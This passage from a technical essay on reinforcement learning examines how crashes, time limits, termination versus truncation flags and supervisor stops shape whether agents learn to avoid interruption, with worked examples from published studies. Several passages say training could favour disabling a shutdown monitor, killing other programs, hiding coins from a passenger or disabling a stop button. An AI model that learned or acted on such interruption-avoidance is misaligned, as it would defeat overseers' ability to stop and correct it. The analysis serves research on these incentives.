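Crashes that nobody can predict, but that certain behavior makes more likely, are harder to spot. Suppose the robot can navigate with a detailed map for a reward of 1 or a rough one for 0.9. The detailed map uses more memory, and the computer crashes on 10% of jobs with it and 5% with the rough one. These rewards and interruption rates are the same as in the earlier supervisor example, so the detailed map again has a value of 5.26 and the rough one 6.21. The robot therefore learns to use the rough map to avoid crashes, which its engineers may have classified as a hardware problem.

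Run length can mislead in a similar way. If a program leaks memory on every step whatever the robot does, the hazard rises during the run but remains exogenous. But if the leak grows with every box the robot records, each record raises the hazard on all later steps, and the robot can learn to keep fewer records long before the memory is full. Agents that type commands into a computer can influence crashes more directly, for example by starting too many programs at once. This can also crash the sandboxes (isolated computers) used to train language models.

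An engineer may want the agent to use less memory. But the same pressure would also favor closing someone else's program to free up memory, or disabling a monitor that shuts down overloaded machines, if the agent tried these during training and they worked.

Fedus and colleagues note that the hazard may depend on both the policy and the environment, so that an agent that heads into dangerous states faces a higher hazard. They acknowledge that their model, which uses a fixed distribution of crash rates, can't represent this.

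Crash logs alone may not be enough to tell whether a hazard depends on behavior, because something else may affect both the behavior and the hazard, as the thunderstorms did for the slow drivers. Choosing the map at random for each job would remove this problem. It would show whether the agent can affect the hazard, but not whether the agent learned a particular habit because of that effect.

### The yoked control

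Psychologists who study animals address that second problem with a yoked control, in which two subjects receive the same events but only one can influence them.

Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, describe an experiment that Seligman and Maier published in 1967. Dogs in one group could end each electric shock by pressing a panel. Each dog in a second group was paired with a dog in the first, and its shocks began and ended with its partner's, whatever it did. A third group received no shocks. Later, the researchers put each dog in a box where it could escape a shock by jumping over a low barrier. Dogs with control over their earlier shocks learned to jump just as readily as dogs with no earlier shocks, but most of the yoked dogs, which had lacked control, never learned.

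Partners had received identical shocks, so the difference had to come from control. Seligman and Maier first concluded that the yoked dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered. They reversed this after later research on rats' brains, concluding that prolonged shock causes passivity by itself and that animals learn that they have control. The yoked design doesn't depend on how animals react to stress, as the later explanation does, so it would also work for reinforcement-learning agents.

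An experiment could compare three identical copies of the warehouse robot. A supervisor ends the first copy's shift on 10% of fast jobs and 5% of careful ones. The second copy's shift ends on the same job as the first's, however the second copy drives. The third works without cut-offs. If cut-offs count as zero, the first copy should learn to drive carefully. Once it does, the second copy faces a 5% risk of a cut-off on each job, however it drives. Fast driving is then worth 6.90 and careful driving 6.21, so the second copy should drive fast. If it also learned to drive carefully, the cause would have to be something other than control over the risk.

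The third copy should also drive fast, but it should differ from the second when choosing between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 1.5 three jobs from now. The later reward is worth 1.09 to the third copy, so it should wait. The same reward is worth 0.94 to the second copy, so it should take the 1 now.

Copies of a model also avoid an old objection to yoking. In 1964, Russell Church pointed out that because two animals differ, the timing of the events will always suit the one in control better than its partner. Testing more pairs doesn't remove this bias. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, notes that copies start out identical, so only the experiment and chance can make them differ.

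The second copy has to act for itself. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent trained only on data that another agent generated failed to learn the task, even though it saw the same data in the same order. A yoked robot that only replayed its partner's shifts might fail to learn avoidance simply because it didn't choose its own actions.

No published experiment appears to have yoked cut-offs in this way. Schulz yoked rewards instead, using pairs of copies of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. The copies had already learned to answer "B, then A" in a two-turn game. One copy in each pair was usually rewarded for that answer and seldom for any other, while its twin received the same rewards whatever it answered. Both received a small penalty for starting with B. Across eight pairs, the copies with control answered "B, then A" in 4,039 of 4,096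 episodes, and their twins did so in 634. The twins mostly switched to "A, then A", which avoided the penalty, the only thing their answers still affected. This is what the argument about hazards would predict for a signal an agent can't influence.

The copies with control also learned a new task faster afterward. In a second experiment, Schulz trained both copies in each pair on identical answers, and the copy whose rewards followed its answers again learned faster in all 16 pairs. The models were small and the games simple, but the same effect could confound a yoked test of cut-offs. An agent that had controlled its cut-offs might learn avoidance in a new task sooner just because it learned everything sooner, so researchers would need to measure its habits before training it further.

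## Fixed time limits and the difference between terminated and truncated

If a run always stops after 1,000 steps, its hazard is zero on the first 999 steps and one on the last, whatever the agent does. The hazard formula therefore predicts no direct pressure to avoid the limit. In practice, the outcome also depends on whether the agent can observe the current time step and on what value the training code uses when time runs out.

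Pardo and colleagues addressed both problems by distinguishing two kinds of time limit. When the limit is part of the task, as in a ninety-minute football match, they recommended including the time remaining in the agent's input. When the task is open-ended and the engineer stops each run early only to restart the agent somewhere new, they recommended bootstrapping from the last state.

### Tasks with a real deadline

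Suppose a simulated robot has 300 steps to travel as far as it can. Being upright and moving fast is worth a lot with 200 steps left and very little with two. Reinforcement-learning theory normally assumes the Markov property, which means that the current state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. A state that includes only position and speed lacks this property here, because how much farther the robot can travel also depends on how many steps are left.

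Pardo and colleagues describe a time-limited task as a stack of identical worlds, one for each step. Each action moves the agent down one world, and an action in the bottom world ends the run. An agent that can't observe the time doesn't know which world it is in, so it has to store a single value for each position, regardless of how much time is left. If a position is worth 10 early in the run and 2 near the end, any single estimate is off by at least 4 in one of the two cases.

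Their remedy is to add the remaining time to what the agent observes. With k steps left, the learner moves its estimate toward

- r, if the run ends on this step
- r + γV(s′, k − 1), otherwise

Entering zero for the future after a timeout is correct here, because a task with a real deadline has no future beyond it.

In the wait-or-jump task, called the Last Moment problem, an agent that has no clock and always makes the same choice in the same state can do no better than never jumping.

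Their Two-Goal Gridworld shows how bootstrapping affects an agent in that position. The agent starts on a random square of a small grid and has three steps. Reaching the top-right corner earns 50, and reaching the bottom-left corner earns 20. Each move costs 1, and standing still costs nothing. A Q-learning agent with a separate table of values for each time step learned the best policy, which is to walk to the nearest goal if there is time and otherwise stand still. An agent with one table for all time steps always set off for the nearest goal, even when it couldn't get there in time.

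The squares next to the two goals get correct values of 49 and 19. On every square farther away, the agent without a clock runs out of time on a third of its moves and bootstraps from the neighboring square on the rest. With a discount factor of 0.99, squares two, three and four moves from the larger goal get values of 31.3, 19.7 and 12.0. The last value should be zero, the return for standing still, because no agent can make four moves in three steps. Bootstrapping has spread value from each square to the next one out. Pardo and colleagues point out that methods that learn from complete returns don't have this problem, since no run ever collected 50 from that far away.

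They then added a clock to PPO agents on 19 standard robot-control tasks and found that it significantly improved performance and stability. Agents without a clock often learned as quickly at first but then leveled off. As an agent improves, it falls over less and reaches the time limit more often, which makes its returns less consistent.

Hopper, the one-legged robot, used its clock most noticeably. In runs of 300 steps, it learned to hop along efficiently and then throw itself forward just before time ran out. A fall ends the run, so for most of it the robot stays upright to keep collecting rewards. In the last few steps, like the driver in Queue of Cars, it has few rewards left to lose, and the extra distance is worth more than what it loses by falling.

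The robot adapted to the time limit without learning to avoid it. No sequence of joint movements gives Hopper a 301st step, so training could not reward it for extending the episode. If a bug in the simulator reset the timer whenever the robot touched a certain spot, the limit would become behavior-contingent, and the robot could use the clock to decide when to go there.

### When the agent cannot see the clock

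Pardo and colleagues note that, to an agent without a clock, a fixed time limit looks like a random interruption whose probability depends on the agent's own policy. In the starting state, the chance of being cut off at each step is 1/T if the agent stays there for all T steps, and zero if it always leaves. The limit can therefore look like something the agent could avoid by being in the right state.

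They did not test whether this illusion teaches avoidance. A small example suggests that it can, if the learner bootstraps.

Suppose the warehouse robot's shift always lasts ten jobs and the robot has no clock. It starts at a dock, where its only option is to drive out to an aisle for a reward of 1. In the aisle, it can stay and work for a reward of 1 or return to the dock for a reward of 0.7. The discount factor is 0.9, and the training code treats the value of the next state as zero when the shift ends. At first, the robot drives out and usually stays in the aisle for the other nine jobs, only rarely trying the return trip.

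One in nine of the robot's aisle jobs is the last of the shift, so the aisle seems to carry a hazard of 1/9. The dock seems safe because the shift almost never ends there. The value of the aisle satisfies V = 1 + 0.9 × (8/9) × V, which gives 5, and the dock is worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. Returning to the dock is then worth 0.7 + 0.8 × 5.5 = 5.1, compared with 5 for staying in the aisle. The robot therefore learns to give up 0.3 of reward to return to the dock, even though the shift lasts ten jobs either way.

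The error comes from comparing the states that the two actions lead to. Without a clock, the robot is no more likely to try the return trip late in the shift than early, so both actions seem equally risky when it chooses between them in the aisle. Returning looks better only because it leads to a state that the robot has mostly visited early in the shift.

Once the robot returns every time, it alternates between the dock and the aisle. In a ten-job shift, the last job then always falls in the aisle, so the dock still looks safe and the robot keeps returning. It collects 8.5 per shift instead of 10. In an eleven-job shift, the last job falls at the dock. Staying in the aisle is then worth 5.43 and returning is worth 4.92, so the robot goes back to staying in the aisle. The dock starts to look safe again, and the cycle repeats.

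A method that learns from complete returns doesn't make this mistake on average. At any point in the shift, returning to the dock earns 0.3 less on that job and doesn't change the rewards on later jobs, so the measured returns are lower by 0.3. Many such methods subtract the state's average return to reduce noise. For an agent without a clock, that average is too low early in the shift and too high late, but the error is the same for both actions, so it doesn't favor either. PPO usually blends complete returns with bootstrapped estimates, so it should be partly prone to the mistake.

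The effect should be weak in most real training. With a limit of 1,000 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, the same robot would give up at most about 0.09 per return trip, compared with 0.4 in the ten-job shift. Pardo and colleagues list other reasons why agents without clocks often do well anyway. The limit may be so long that the agent rarely reaches it, as in Atari games with five-minute limits, or the agent may be able to tell the time from something it can see, such as the distance it has traveled.

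One of their agents, Hopper, did learn something like timidity. When trained without a clock or discounting, it learned to stay in one place and collect the bonus for remaining upright. But this is poor evidence that it was trying to avoid the time limit, because falling is a real danger that Hopper can avoid, and training without discounting was very unstable.

Either remedy would correct the warehouse robot's behavior. With a clock, the robot would compare both actions at the same point in the shift and learn that returning loses 0.3. If the code instead bootstrapped at the end of the shift, the aisle and the dock would both be worth 10 and returning would be worth 9.7.

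### Limits that exist only in training

Hopper's final dive suits a robot with 300 steps to live and would ruin one that has to keep going. For open-ended tasks, Pardo and colleagues propose partial-episode bootstrapping, in which the learner values the last state as if the run had continued. With n steps left before the limit, the value of a state is

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(sₙ)]

where sₙ is the state in which the time limit catches the agent. In the one-step update, a timeout then counts as an ordinary step.

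On the Two-Goal Gridworld, an agent trained this way learned to head for the 50-point goal from every square, although no run lasted more than three steps. Its value for the square four moves from that goal was 44.6 instead of 12.0. Bootstrapping joined routes from separate short runs into a longer one that the agent had never completed.

Hopper trained on episodes of only 200 steps and learned to hop for at least a million, about two hours of simulated time. The group also built a task with no end, in which a ball pushes a cube to a target and a new target appears each time the cube arrives. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target. In tests of 1,000 steps, the agent with partial-episode bootstrapping reached far more targets than standard PPO.

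Their last experiment concerns experience replay, in which a learner stores past steps and learns from random samples of them. Zhang and Sutton had found in 2017 that a large store could badly slow learning. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this on a gridworld with a 200-step limit, then changed only the treatment of timeouts. Learning became much faster, and the size of the store had little effect.

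They explain that the places where an agent runs out of time change as its behavior changes, so old timeouts mislead the learner. In this gridworld, each step has a reward of −1, so treating a timeout as having a future value of zero overestimates the true value. Squares where the agent ran out of time early in training therefore look better than they are. A large replay buffer keeps those records in use long after the agent has learned to get past those squares.

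Methods that learn from complete returns have no estimate of future rewards to add at the time limit. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore lets runs continue past the nominal limit until the missing rewards can have little effect on the return. If no reward exceeds 1 and γ is 0.99, about 460 extra steps bring the error below 1 for every state before the limit.

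### How "done" became two signals

Reinforcement-learning researchers mostly connect their agents to environments through a standard software interface, OpenAI Gym or its successor, Gymnasium. After each action, Gym used to return an observation, a reward and a "done" flag, which signaled the program to start a new run. A separate field recorded whether a time limit had ended the run. The Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, found that many implementations ignored this field and treated all endings alike.

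The mistake fits in one line of code. Programmers computed the target for the value estimate as

reward + γ × (1 − done) × V(next state)

This sets the future value to zero at every ending, including time limits. *Handling Time Limits*, a Farama Foundation tutorial, corrects this by replacing "done" with "terminated". In July 2022 the foundation checked the first four Google results for "DQN tutorial" (DQN is Q-learning with a neural network). Only one, for Google's TensorFlow Agents library, handled time limits correctly. That library returns a discount factor instead of a "done" flag, so the number the learner multiplies by already accounts for whether the episode terminated or was truncated.

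The Farama Foundation considered adopting the same design, with a discount factor, or a richer "done" value that old programs could still read as true or false. It rejected the richer value because old code would have kept running with the error. The discount factor had a similar drawback, and the foundation also thought that an environment should not prescribe part of the learning method. The *v0.25.0 Release notes* announced a function that returns five values instead of four, with separate flags for termination and truncation, and version 0.26 made this the standard.

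People who evaluate robots can make the same mistake without training anything. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) describes "truncation bias", which arises when evaluators assume a robot that ran out of time would never have finished. This makes a slow but competent policy look like a failing one.

The distinction also appears in work on language-model agents. *Learning What to Investigate Next* (2026) trains an agent for long research projects. The software splits a project's record whenever it becomes too long for the model to read at once, and the training rule is that "only true environment termination may stop value bootstrapping." However, many language models are trained without a value function, so they have no value estimate to insert at a cutoff.

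### The label and the agent's influence

The two flags set B in the hazard formula, so the same ending can carry direct pressure or none. In *Gymnasium*, Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difference with a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish line counts as termination, the car can cross it at a speed that would put it into the wall a moment later, whereas under truncation it slows down for the next corner even though the race ends before it gets there.

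Neither the terminated flag nor the truncated flag records whether the agent can influence the ending, and published definitions conflict on some endings that it can influence. The Farama Foundation's tutorial lists a robot going out of bounds as truncation, on the grounds that the boundary is not part of the task. Towers and colleagues define termination as any ending that depends on the state and truncation as one that depends on time, which would make going out of bounds a termination. The cut-off is behavior-contingent under both definitions, because how the robot drives affects whether it crosses the boundary.

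The choice of label can reverse what the robot learns, as it did when a supervisor stopped fast driving. Suppose a route along the boundary earns 1 per job, with a 10% chance of crossing the line and ending the run, and an inner route earns 0.8 with no risk of crossing. With γ = 0.9, the inner route is worth 8 under either label. The boundary route is worth 5.26 if a crossing counts as termination, and 10 if it counts as truncation and the learner's value estimate is accurate.

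A deadline built into the task is the opposite case, and the foundation counts it as termination. It supplies a wrapper, a small piece of add-on code, that gives the agent the current time step. B is zero, but no action changes the hazard, so an agent that knows the time step plans around the deadline and has no reason to try to avoid it.

| | Marked as termination | Marked as truncation |
|---|---|---|
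| The agent can't change the hazard | A deadline that belongs to the task: the agent plans around it | A step limit added for training: the agent acts as if the run will continue |
| The agent can change the hazard | Hopper's fall: direct pressure to avoid it | Leaving the allowed area: no direct pressure if the value estimate is right |

Marking a cut-off as truncation does not cancel a penalty that the programmer has added to the reward. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, the final method treats emergency stops as truncations but also gives each one a reward of −1. The target for a step that triggers a stop is −1 + γV(s′), whereas termination would make it −1. The policy still learns to avoid stops, as the researchers intended, but the penalty is only the one point they chose, and the target still includes the reward the policy could have earned afterward.

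### When the value at the cut-off is wrong

Truncation removes the direct pressure to avoid the cut-off only if the learner's estimate of future reward is right. If the estimate is too low, some of that pressure remains, and if it is too high, the agent gains by being cut off. Pardo and colleagues acknowledge that bootstrapping needs reliable predictions, and recommend starting runs from many different states so that the learner sees enough to make them.

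Marking a cutoff as truncation works well for time limits, which usually stop the agent in states that it also passes through in the middle of other runs. It works badly for a boundary that ends every run that crosses it, because the learner never observes what follows a crossing and so never updates its value estimates for states outside the boundary. If those estimates are stored in a table that starts at zero, they stay at zero, and truncation has the same effect as termination.

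A neural network would estimate the value of the ground outside by extrapolating from states inside the boundary, and the estimate could be almost any number. Suppose it is 20. Then even if the boundary route earned only 0.8 per job and the safe inner route earned 1, the boundary route would be worth 13.7 and the inner route 10, so the robot would accept a lower reward for a chance to leave its area.

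The learner can also evaluate the wrong state. Training programs often run many copies of an environment at once and restart each one automatically. *Deep Dive* (Towers, 2025) describes a mode in which the observation returned at the end of a run is the first observation of the next run, while the true last observation is stored in a separate field. A programmer who bootstraps from the returned observation teaches the learner that every cut-off sends the agent back to the start. If the agent can cause the cut-off, it would then gain by doing so from a bad position, as when a robot stuck in a corner drives out of bounds. *rl-triton* (2026), a library of fast training routines, avoids the error by requiring a separate continuation value for truncated runs.

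Experience replay adds another difficulty, because a value estimate that was accurate when the run ended may be out of date when the learner reuses it. PPO can rely on its current estimate because it discards its data after each round of updates. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) trained walking robots with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which stores its experience and reuses it many times. They saved the last observation before each restart and recomputed its value whenever the learner used it. With this and several other changes, SAC matched PPO's returns on all seven robots, whereas earlier versions had fallen behind. They made these changes together, so the results don't show how much the treatment of timeouts contributed.

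Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026), in *ReBound*, tested the effect of the cut-off value more directly, on model race cars a tenth of full size. When a car hit a wall, an automatic controller backed it away within a few seconds and driving resumed, so a collision cost time but didn't end the task. They compared three values for the future after a collision:

- Zero, the usual choice. They call the lost future a "hidden collision penalty", because it appears nowhere in the reward function.
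- The full value of the state after recovery, as if recovery took a single step. This follows *Intelligent Switching for Reset-Free RL* (2024), which bootstraps whenever control passes from one policy to another.
- The same value discounted by the actual recovery time. Recovery took 38 steps on average, so with γ = 0.99 a collision cost about a third of the future.

They tested the third value with and without reward centering, which subtracts the average reward from each step's reward to keep the estimates stable. Each figure below is the share of 50 simulated test runs that ended in a collision.

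| Future after a collision | LabTrack | Moscow Raceway | Oschersleben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 70% | 87% | 73% |
| Full value, as if recovery took one step | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Discounted by recovery time | 50% | 97% | 93% |
| Discounted by recovery time, with reward centering | 3% | 30% | 33% |

The cars that had learned to expect the full value crashed in every test run, which is consistent with the learner overvaluing what follows a collision. They still received a penalty for hitting a wall at speed, but it wasn't large enough to make them slow down.

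The zero-value cars are more surprising, because they had the most to lose from a collision and still crashed far more often than the best cars. Strong pressure to avoid something doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn to avoid it well. Honda and colleagues found that the true value under this rule drops almost to zero just before an impact, and that the network smoothed out the drop, so the learner underestimated the danger where the car most needed to brake.

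Without reward centering, cars trained with the correct value crashed more often than the zero-value cars on the two longer tracks. The value the network learned could also differ greatly from the one in the code. When the researchers changed the recorded recovery time to 640 steps, less than 1% of the later value should have remained, but small networks retrained on those records still retained 31%.

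## Cut-offs that depend on the agent's state or conduct

Engineers often want a robot to avoid a cut-off because it is triggered by something the robot should not do, such as falling over. They can teach this without a penalty for falling. If they end the run at each fall and count all later reward as zero, the robot loses the reward it would have earned by staying up, and the hazard formula predicts that it will learn to stay upright.

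### Ending the run at a fall

In *DeepMimic*, Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018) trained simulated characters to copy motion-capture recordings of people. On each step, a character earns a reward of up to 1, depending on how closely its pose and movement match the recording. A run lasts 20 seconds but ends early if a body part such as the head or torso touches the ground, and the character earns nothing for the remaining time. For comparison, the researchers trained other characters whose runs always lasted the full 20 seconds, even after a fall. The scores below are shares of the maximum possible reward.

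| Movement | Training runs end at a fall | Training runs always last 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.791 | 0.379 |
| Sideflip | 0.823 | 0.355 |
| Spinkick | 0.848 | 0.358 |
| Walk | 0.980 | 0.974 |

In the tests that produced these scores, no run ended early for either group, so the gap reflects what the characters had learned. Most of the figures come from a single training run, though the researchers saw consistent behavior when they repeated the training.

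Without the early ending, a character could learn to fall over and mime the movement on the ground, which still earned some of the reward. Ending the run when the character fell removed that reward. The early ending made little difference to walking, probably because walking is easy enough to learn that lying down never looks like a good alternative.

These scores reflect both direct pressure and a change in the training data, because ending the run causes both. Early in training, a character falls within moments and, without the cut-off, would spend most of a 20-second run struggling on the ground. *DeepMimic* notes that much of the network's capacity would then go into modeling those useless states. An experimenter could separate the two effects by restarting the character at each fall but bootstrapping from its last state, which would keep the cleaner data and remove most of the pressure.

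### What the agent has to lose

Direct pressure grows with V − B, so an engineer can strengthen it by making survival worth more. Many walking tasks do this with a survival bonus, a fixed reward for every step on which the character has not fallen.

In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) tried bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a simulated two-legged walker. They trained ten walkers with each bonus, then left the bonus out of the scores when testing them. A bonus of 1 gave by far the best results. The walker tended to fall forward when the bonus was too small, and balanced without ever taking a step when it was too large.

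A small calculation shows how the second failure can arise. Suppose walking earns 2 per step and carries a 1% risk of a fall, while standing still earns nothing and is perfectly safe. With γ = 0.99, the discount factor in that study, the values are:

| Survival bonus | Walking | Standing still |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 150.8 | 100 |
| 5 | 351.8 | 500 |

Standing still earns more reward than walking once the bonus passes about 2. The risk of falling is the same in every row, but a fall loses the agent more reward as the bonus rises.

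The walker without a bonus has the opposite problem. Before it can walk, toppling forward earns it some reward for forward speed, and it loses little when the run ends. The task also deducts reward for effort and for straining the joints, so the rest of the run might bring in negative total reward.

### Cut-offs that exist only in the learner's calculation

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, short for "Constraints as Terminations", used avoidable cut-offs to teach a four-legged robot named Solo-12 more than 60 limits at once. The limits covered such things as motor torque, the force of each footfall and collisions of the knees. On every step, the software computes a termination probability

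δ = maxᵢ pᵢ · min(vᵢ / mᵢ, 1)

where vᵢ is how far the robot exceeds limit i, mᵢ is a running average of the worst recent violations of that limit, and pᵢ is the highest probability the limit can produce. The learner multiplies the step's reward by 1 − δ and treats the run as having ended with probability δ.

A violation does not restart the simulated robot, so it keeps walking. The cut-off exists only in the learner's calculation, so the method applies direct pressure but still keeps the data that follows a violation.

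For limits the robot should never break, such as a ban on knocking its body against something, pᵢ is 1. For the others, it rises from 0.05 to 0.25 as training proceeds. If the robot could earn a reward of 1 per step forever, its discounted future reward at γ = 0.99 would be 100. Late in training, one step at the worst violation of a softer limit would reduce that by about 25, which is more than the robot could gain from a small increase in speed. The method assumes that rewards are never negative, since otherwise a robot could gain by breaking a limit.

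On flat ground in simulation, the robot earned a total reward of 682.9 and exceeded its torque limit 0.5% of the time. With a method that instead penalizes violations in the policy update, it earned 593.2 and exceeded the limit 8% of the time. It earned no reward under two stricter versions of the cut-off. One ended all future reward at any violation, and the other set pᵢ to 1 for every limit.

Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that the strict cut-off failed because an untrained robot always breaks some limit. Every action then has a hazard of 1 in the hazard formula, so h₁ − h₂ is zero and safer actions have no advantage. A trained robot could avoid this cut-off, but for an untrained one it acts like an exogenous cut-off. The graded version works because a small violation has a lower hazard than a large one, so safer actions have an advantage even while the robot is still breaking limits.

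In tests of the policies from four training runs, the real robot attempted each obstacle ten times per run. It climbed stairs head-on every time but sideways in only 42.5% of attempts, because it often refused to go. Refusing is avoidance in the sense used here, since the robot gave up the reward for following its speed command and so avoided a risky climb.

In another version, ignoring the speed command also counted as a violation, so not climbing risked a cut-off too. That robot managed the sideways stairs in 85% of attempts. It exceeded the torque limit 1.7% of the time on average across all the obstacles, compared with 0.5% for the first version.

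### A passenger who keeps count

A single fall or excessive torque can trigger a cut-off, but a human supervisor may forgive one mistake and lose patience after several. To model this second case, Tennenholtz and colleagues extend the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, by letting the chance of a stop depend on everything the agent has done so far in the run.

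Each action in each state has a cost, c(s,a), that the agent can't see. The costs add up to a running total C, which includes the current action, and the chance of being stopped on this step is

h = ρ(C − b), where ρ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here ρ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and the constant b represents the supervisor's tolerance. Costs can also be negative, so good behavior can make up for earlier mistakes.

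In their experiments, b was 6. One of them involved a driving game in which the passenger disliked coins, and each coin the car collected had a cost of 1. The formula gives these risks if the total stays the same for thirty steps:

| Coins counted against the car | Chance of a stop on each step | Chance of lasting thirty steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 93% |
| 1 | 0.67% | 82% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 58% |
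| 3 | 4.7% | 23% |
| 4 | 11.9% | 2% |

With no costs at all, the agent survives each step with probability 1 − ρ(−b), or 0.9975. This is the random crash again, with an effective discount of 0.9975. (The paper prints this discount as ρ(−b), but under its own definitions that is the chance of being stopped, 0.0025.)

When costs do add up, the discount depends on the agent's record. The Bellman equation, which expresses the value of one step in terms of the value of the next, becomes

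Q(s,a,C) = r(s,a) + [1 − ρ(C − b)] E[Q(s′,a′,C + c(s′,a′))]

This is the hazard formula with B = 0 and no discounting apart from the risk of being stopped. Collecting a coin reduces the weight of all later rewards but leaves the reward r on that step unchanged. A reward thirty steps away counts for 93% of its value when the car has no coins on its record, and 58% when it has two.

Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that an agent can act optimally if it knows only its current state and the running total of its costs. It first has to estimate those costs, and their method does this by fitting them to the record of when the supervisor did and did not stop the agent. Each step without a stop counts as evidence that recent behavior was acceptable. They also prove that the error in an action's estimated cost shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of times the agent has tried that action.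 The costs are harder to learn when stops are either very rare or almost certain, because one more mistake then hardly changes the chance of a stop.

The practical version trains three neural networks to estimate the costs and uses the lowest estimate, so that uncertainty doesn't deter the agent from actions it has rarely tried. The agent receives the estimated total cost as an extra input, and the learner uses the estimated chance of survival as its discount factor.

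### Results with simulated and human passengers

In the driving game, Backseat Driver, a car earns rewards for overtaking other cars on an endless five-lane road. The car can see the coins, but it can learn that they matter only from the passenger's stops.

A second version used human judgments. Five people watched recorded drives with the deliberately vague instruction to stop the car in situations of "continual discomfort". They often stopped cars that switched lanes back and forth for no apparent reason. The researchers trained a model on the 512 stops and used it in place of the passenger. They also tested small versions of four Atari games. In one of them, Breakout, the hidden penalty was for keeping the paddle near the edges of the screen.

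The table compares the paper's method with three others: a plain policy gradient, one with memory of earlier steps, and one with a fixed penalty for being stopped. Each figure is the average total reward over five training runs.

| | Plain | With memory | With a penalty | Their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, coins | 5.3 | 3.4 | 5.9 | 8.7 |
| Driving, human stops | 4.9 | 5.0 | 7.4 | 8.3 |
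| Breakout | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 8.2 |

The table reports rewards, not rates of avoidance. A car could score higher by lasting longer, by overtaking more often while it lasted, or both, so the table is only indirect evidence that the agents learned avoidance.

The plain agents scored low even though their actions affected the hazard just as much. The plain car saw only the last four frames of the game, but the passenger remembered a coin for thirty of the car's decisions, so the car could lose a ride because of coins that had long since left the screen. Agents with memory did no better than the plain ones with the human stops, and did worse in the other two games. Having the history was apparently not enough, because the agent still had to work out which of many earlier actions had led to a rare event.

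Another comparison suggests that the discount matters. When the researchers kept the estimated total as an input but returned to a fixed discount of 0.99, the Breakout score fell from 8.2 to 0.5, and the two driving scores fell to 6.9 and 5.9. They describe the plain method as ignoring termination, so part of its disadvantage may come from how it valued the future after a stop.

The plain agents had a strong incentive to avoid the cut-off but did not learn how, just as the model race cars kept hitting walls.

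### Two ways to lower the hazard

Tennenholtz and colleagues argue that avoiding termination and maximizing reward are aligned goals, though they may seem to conflict, because an agent that survives longer can collect more reward. This is true in their model, where rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent earns nothing after termination.

But this doesn't show whether the agent's goals match the passenger's. In one of their examples, a passenger may stop a car that is driving safely because the ride feels dangerous. The car can then learn to drive in a way that feels safe, which may or may not be safer. They also warn that an agent could learn biased preferences, or that people could mislead it on purpose.

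A car can lower the hazard h by collecting fewer coins or by hiding the coins from its passenger, and the equation treats both the same way. The car in Backseat Driver could only move left, move right or stay in its lane, so it had to please the passenger to keep going. If it had more options, training would favor whichever one lowered the hazard with the least loss of reward, and that might be disabling the stop button, as in the off-switch gridworld.

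When cut-offs are used to teach a simulated walker, a fall is a safe choice because the walker can't alter gravity. An agent has more ways to interfere when a human decides whether to stop the run.

### Agents that end the run on purpose

The same cut-off can attract an agent that expects the rest of the run to be worth less than zero. Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State*, tested this by changing only the sign of the rewards.

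The task was to balance a double pendulum, two poles joined end to end. He added a constant to the rewards so that they were always positive in one version and always negative in the other. He trained two algorithms, one based on PPO and one on SAC, with three values assigned to the future after an ending. Each score below is an average over 12 training runs, and higher is better.

| Value after an ending | PPO-based, positive | PPO-based, negative | SAC-based, positive | SAC-based, negative |
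|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5,500.9 | 35.6 | 8,662.3 | 35.5 |
| Estimated value of the last state | 1,030.8 | 61.2 | 9,357.1 | 6,442.9 |
| A deliberate underestimate | 8,002.7 | 6,019.9 | 9,358.4 | 8,132.1 |

When the state after a failure was given a value of zero, switching to negative rewards reduced both algorithms' scores by more than 99%. The 12 runs gave almost identical scores, so bad luck can't explain the result. Kobayashi's explanation is that the learner keeps returning to the failure because every other state has a negative value, which makes zero too high.

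The SAC-based agents learned to balance under negative rewards once the code bootstrapped from the last state, which suggests that they had failed earlier because the code valued that state at zero. Their low scores alone would not have shown this, since they could also mean that the agents had failed to learn. The PPO-based agents did badly with bootstrapping whether rewards were positive or negative. Because no run continues past an ending, the network has no data on what follows the last state, and its estimate of that state's value is only a guess.

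Kobayashi's remedy sets the value after any ending below the learner's estimate for continuing, so that ending the run never looks better than going on. This fixed the problem in both algorithms. But it also undervalues successful endings, so an agent that has finished its task may keep looking for something better.

An agent that is only trying to end a run can also look competent. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, agents had to imitate an expert in small grid worlds and received a negative reward on every step. In the two simplest grids, they learned to reach the goal because that was the only way to end the run. The paper reports that they did so even when the reward was the same for every action and contained no information about the expert.

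Other grids had more ways to end the run. In one, touching lava ended it just as reaching the goal did, and in another, opening any of four doors ended it, though only the red one was correct. In these grids, agents with negative rewards settled on worse policies, as did agents that used Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy of learning a reward for the state after the end. That remedy gives every ending the same learned value, so it doesn't distinguish the goal from the lava.

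*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, includes a pair of tests for this bias. An agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or step into a third state that ends the run. Every step earns 1 in the first test and −1 in the second. An algorithm that always ends the run early does well on the second test and badly on the first, so an engineer who ran only the second would think the algorithm worked.

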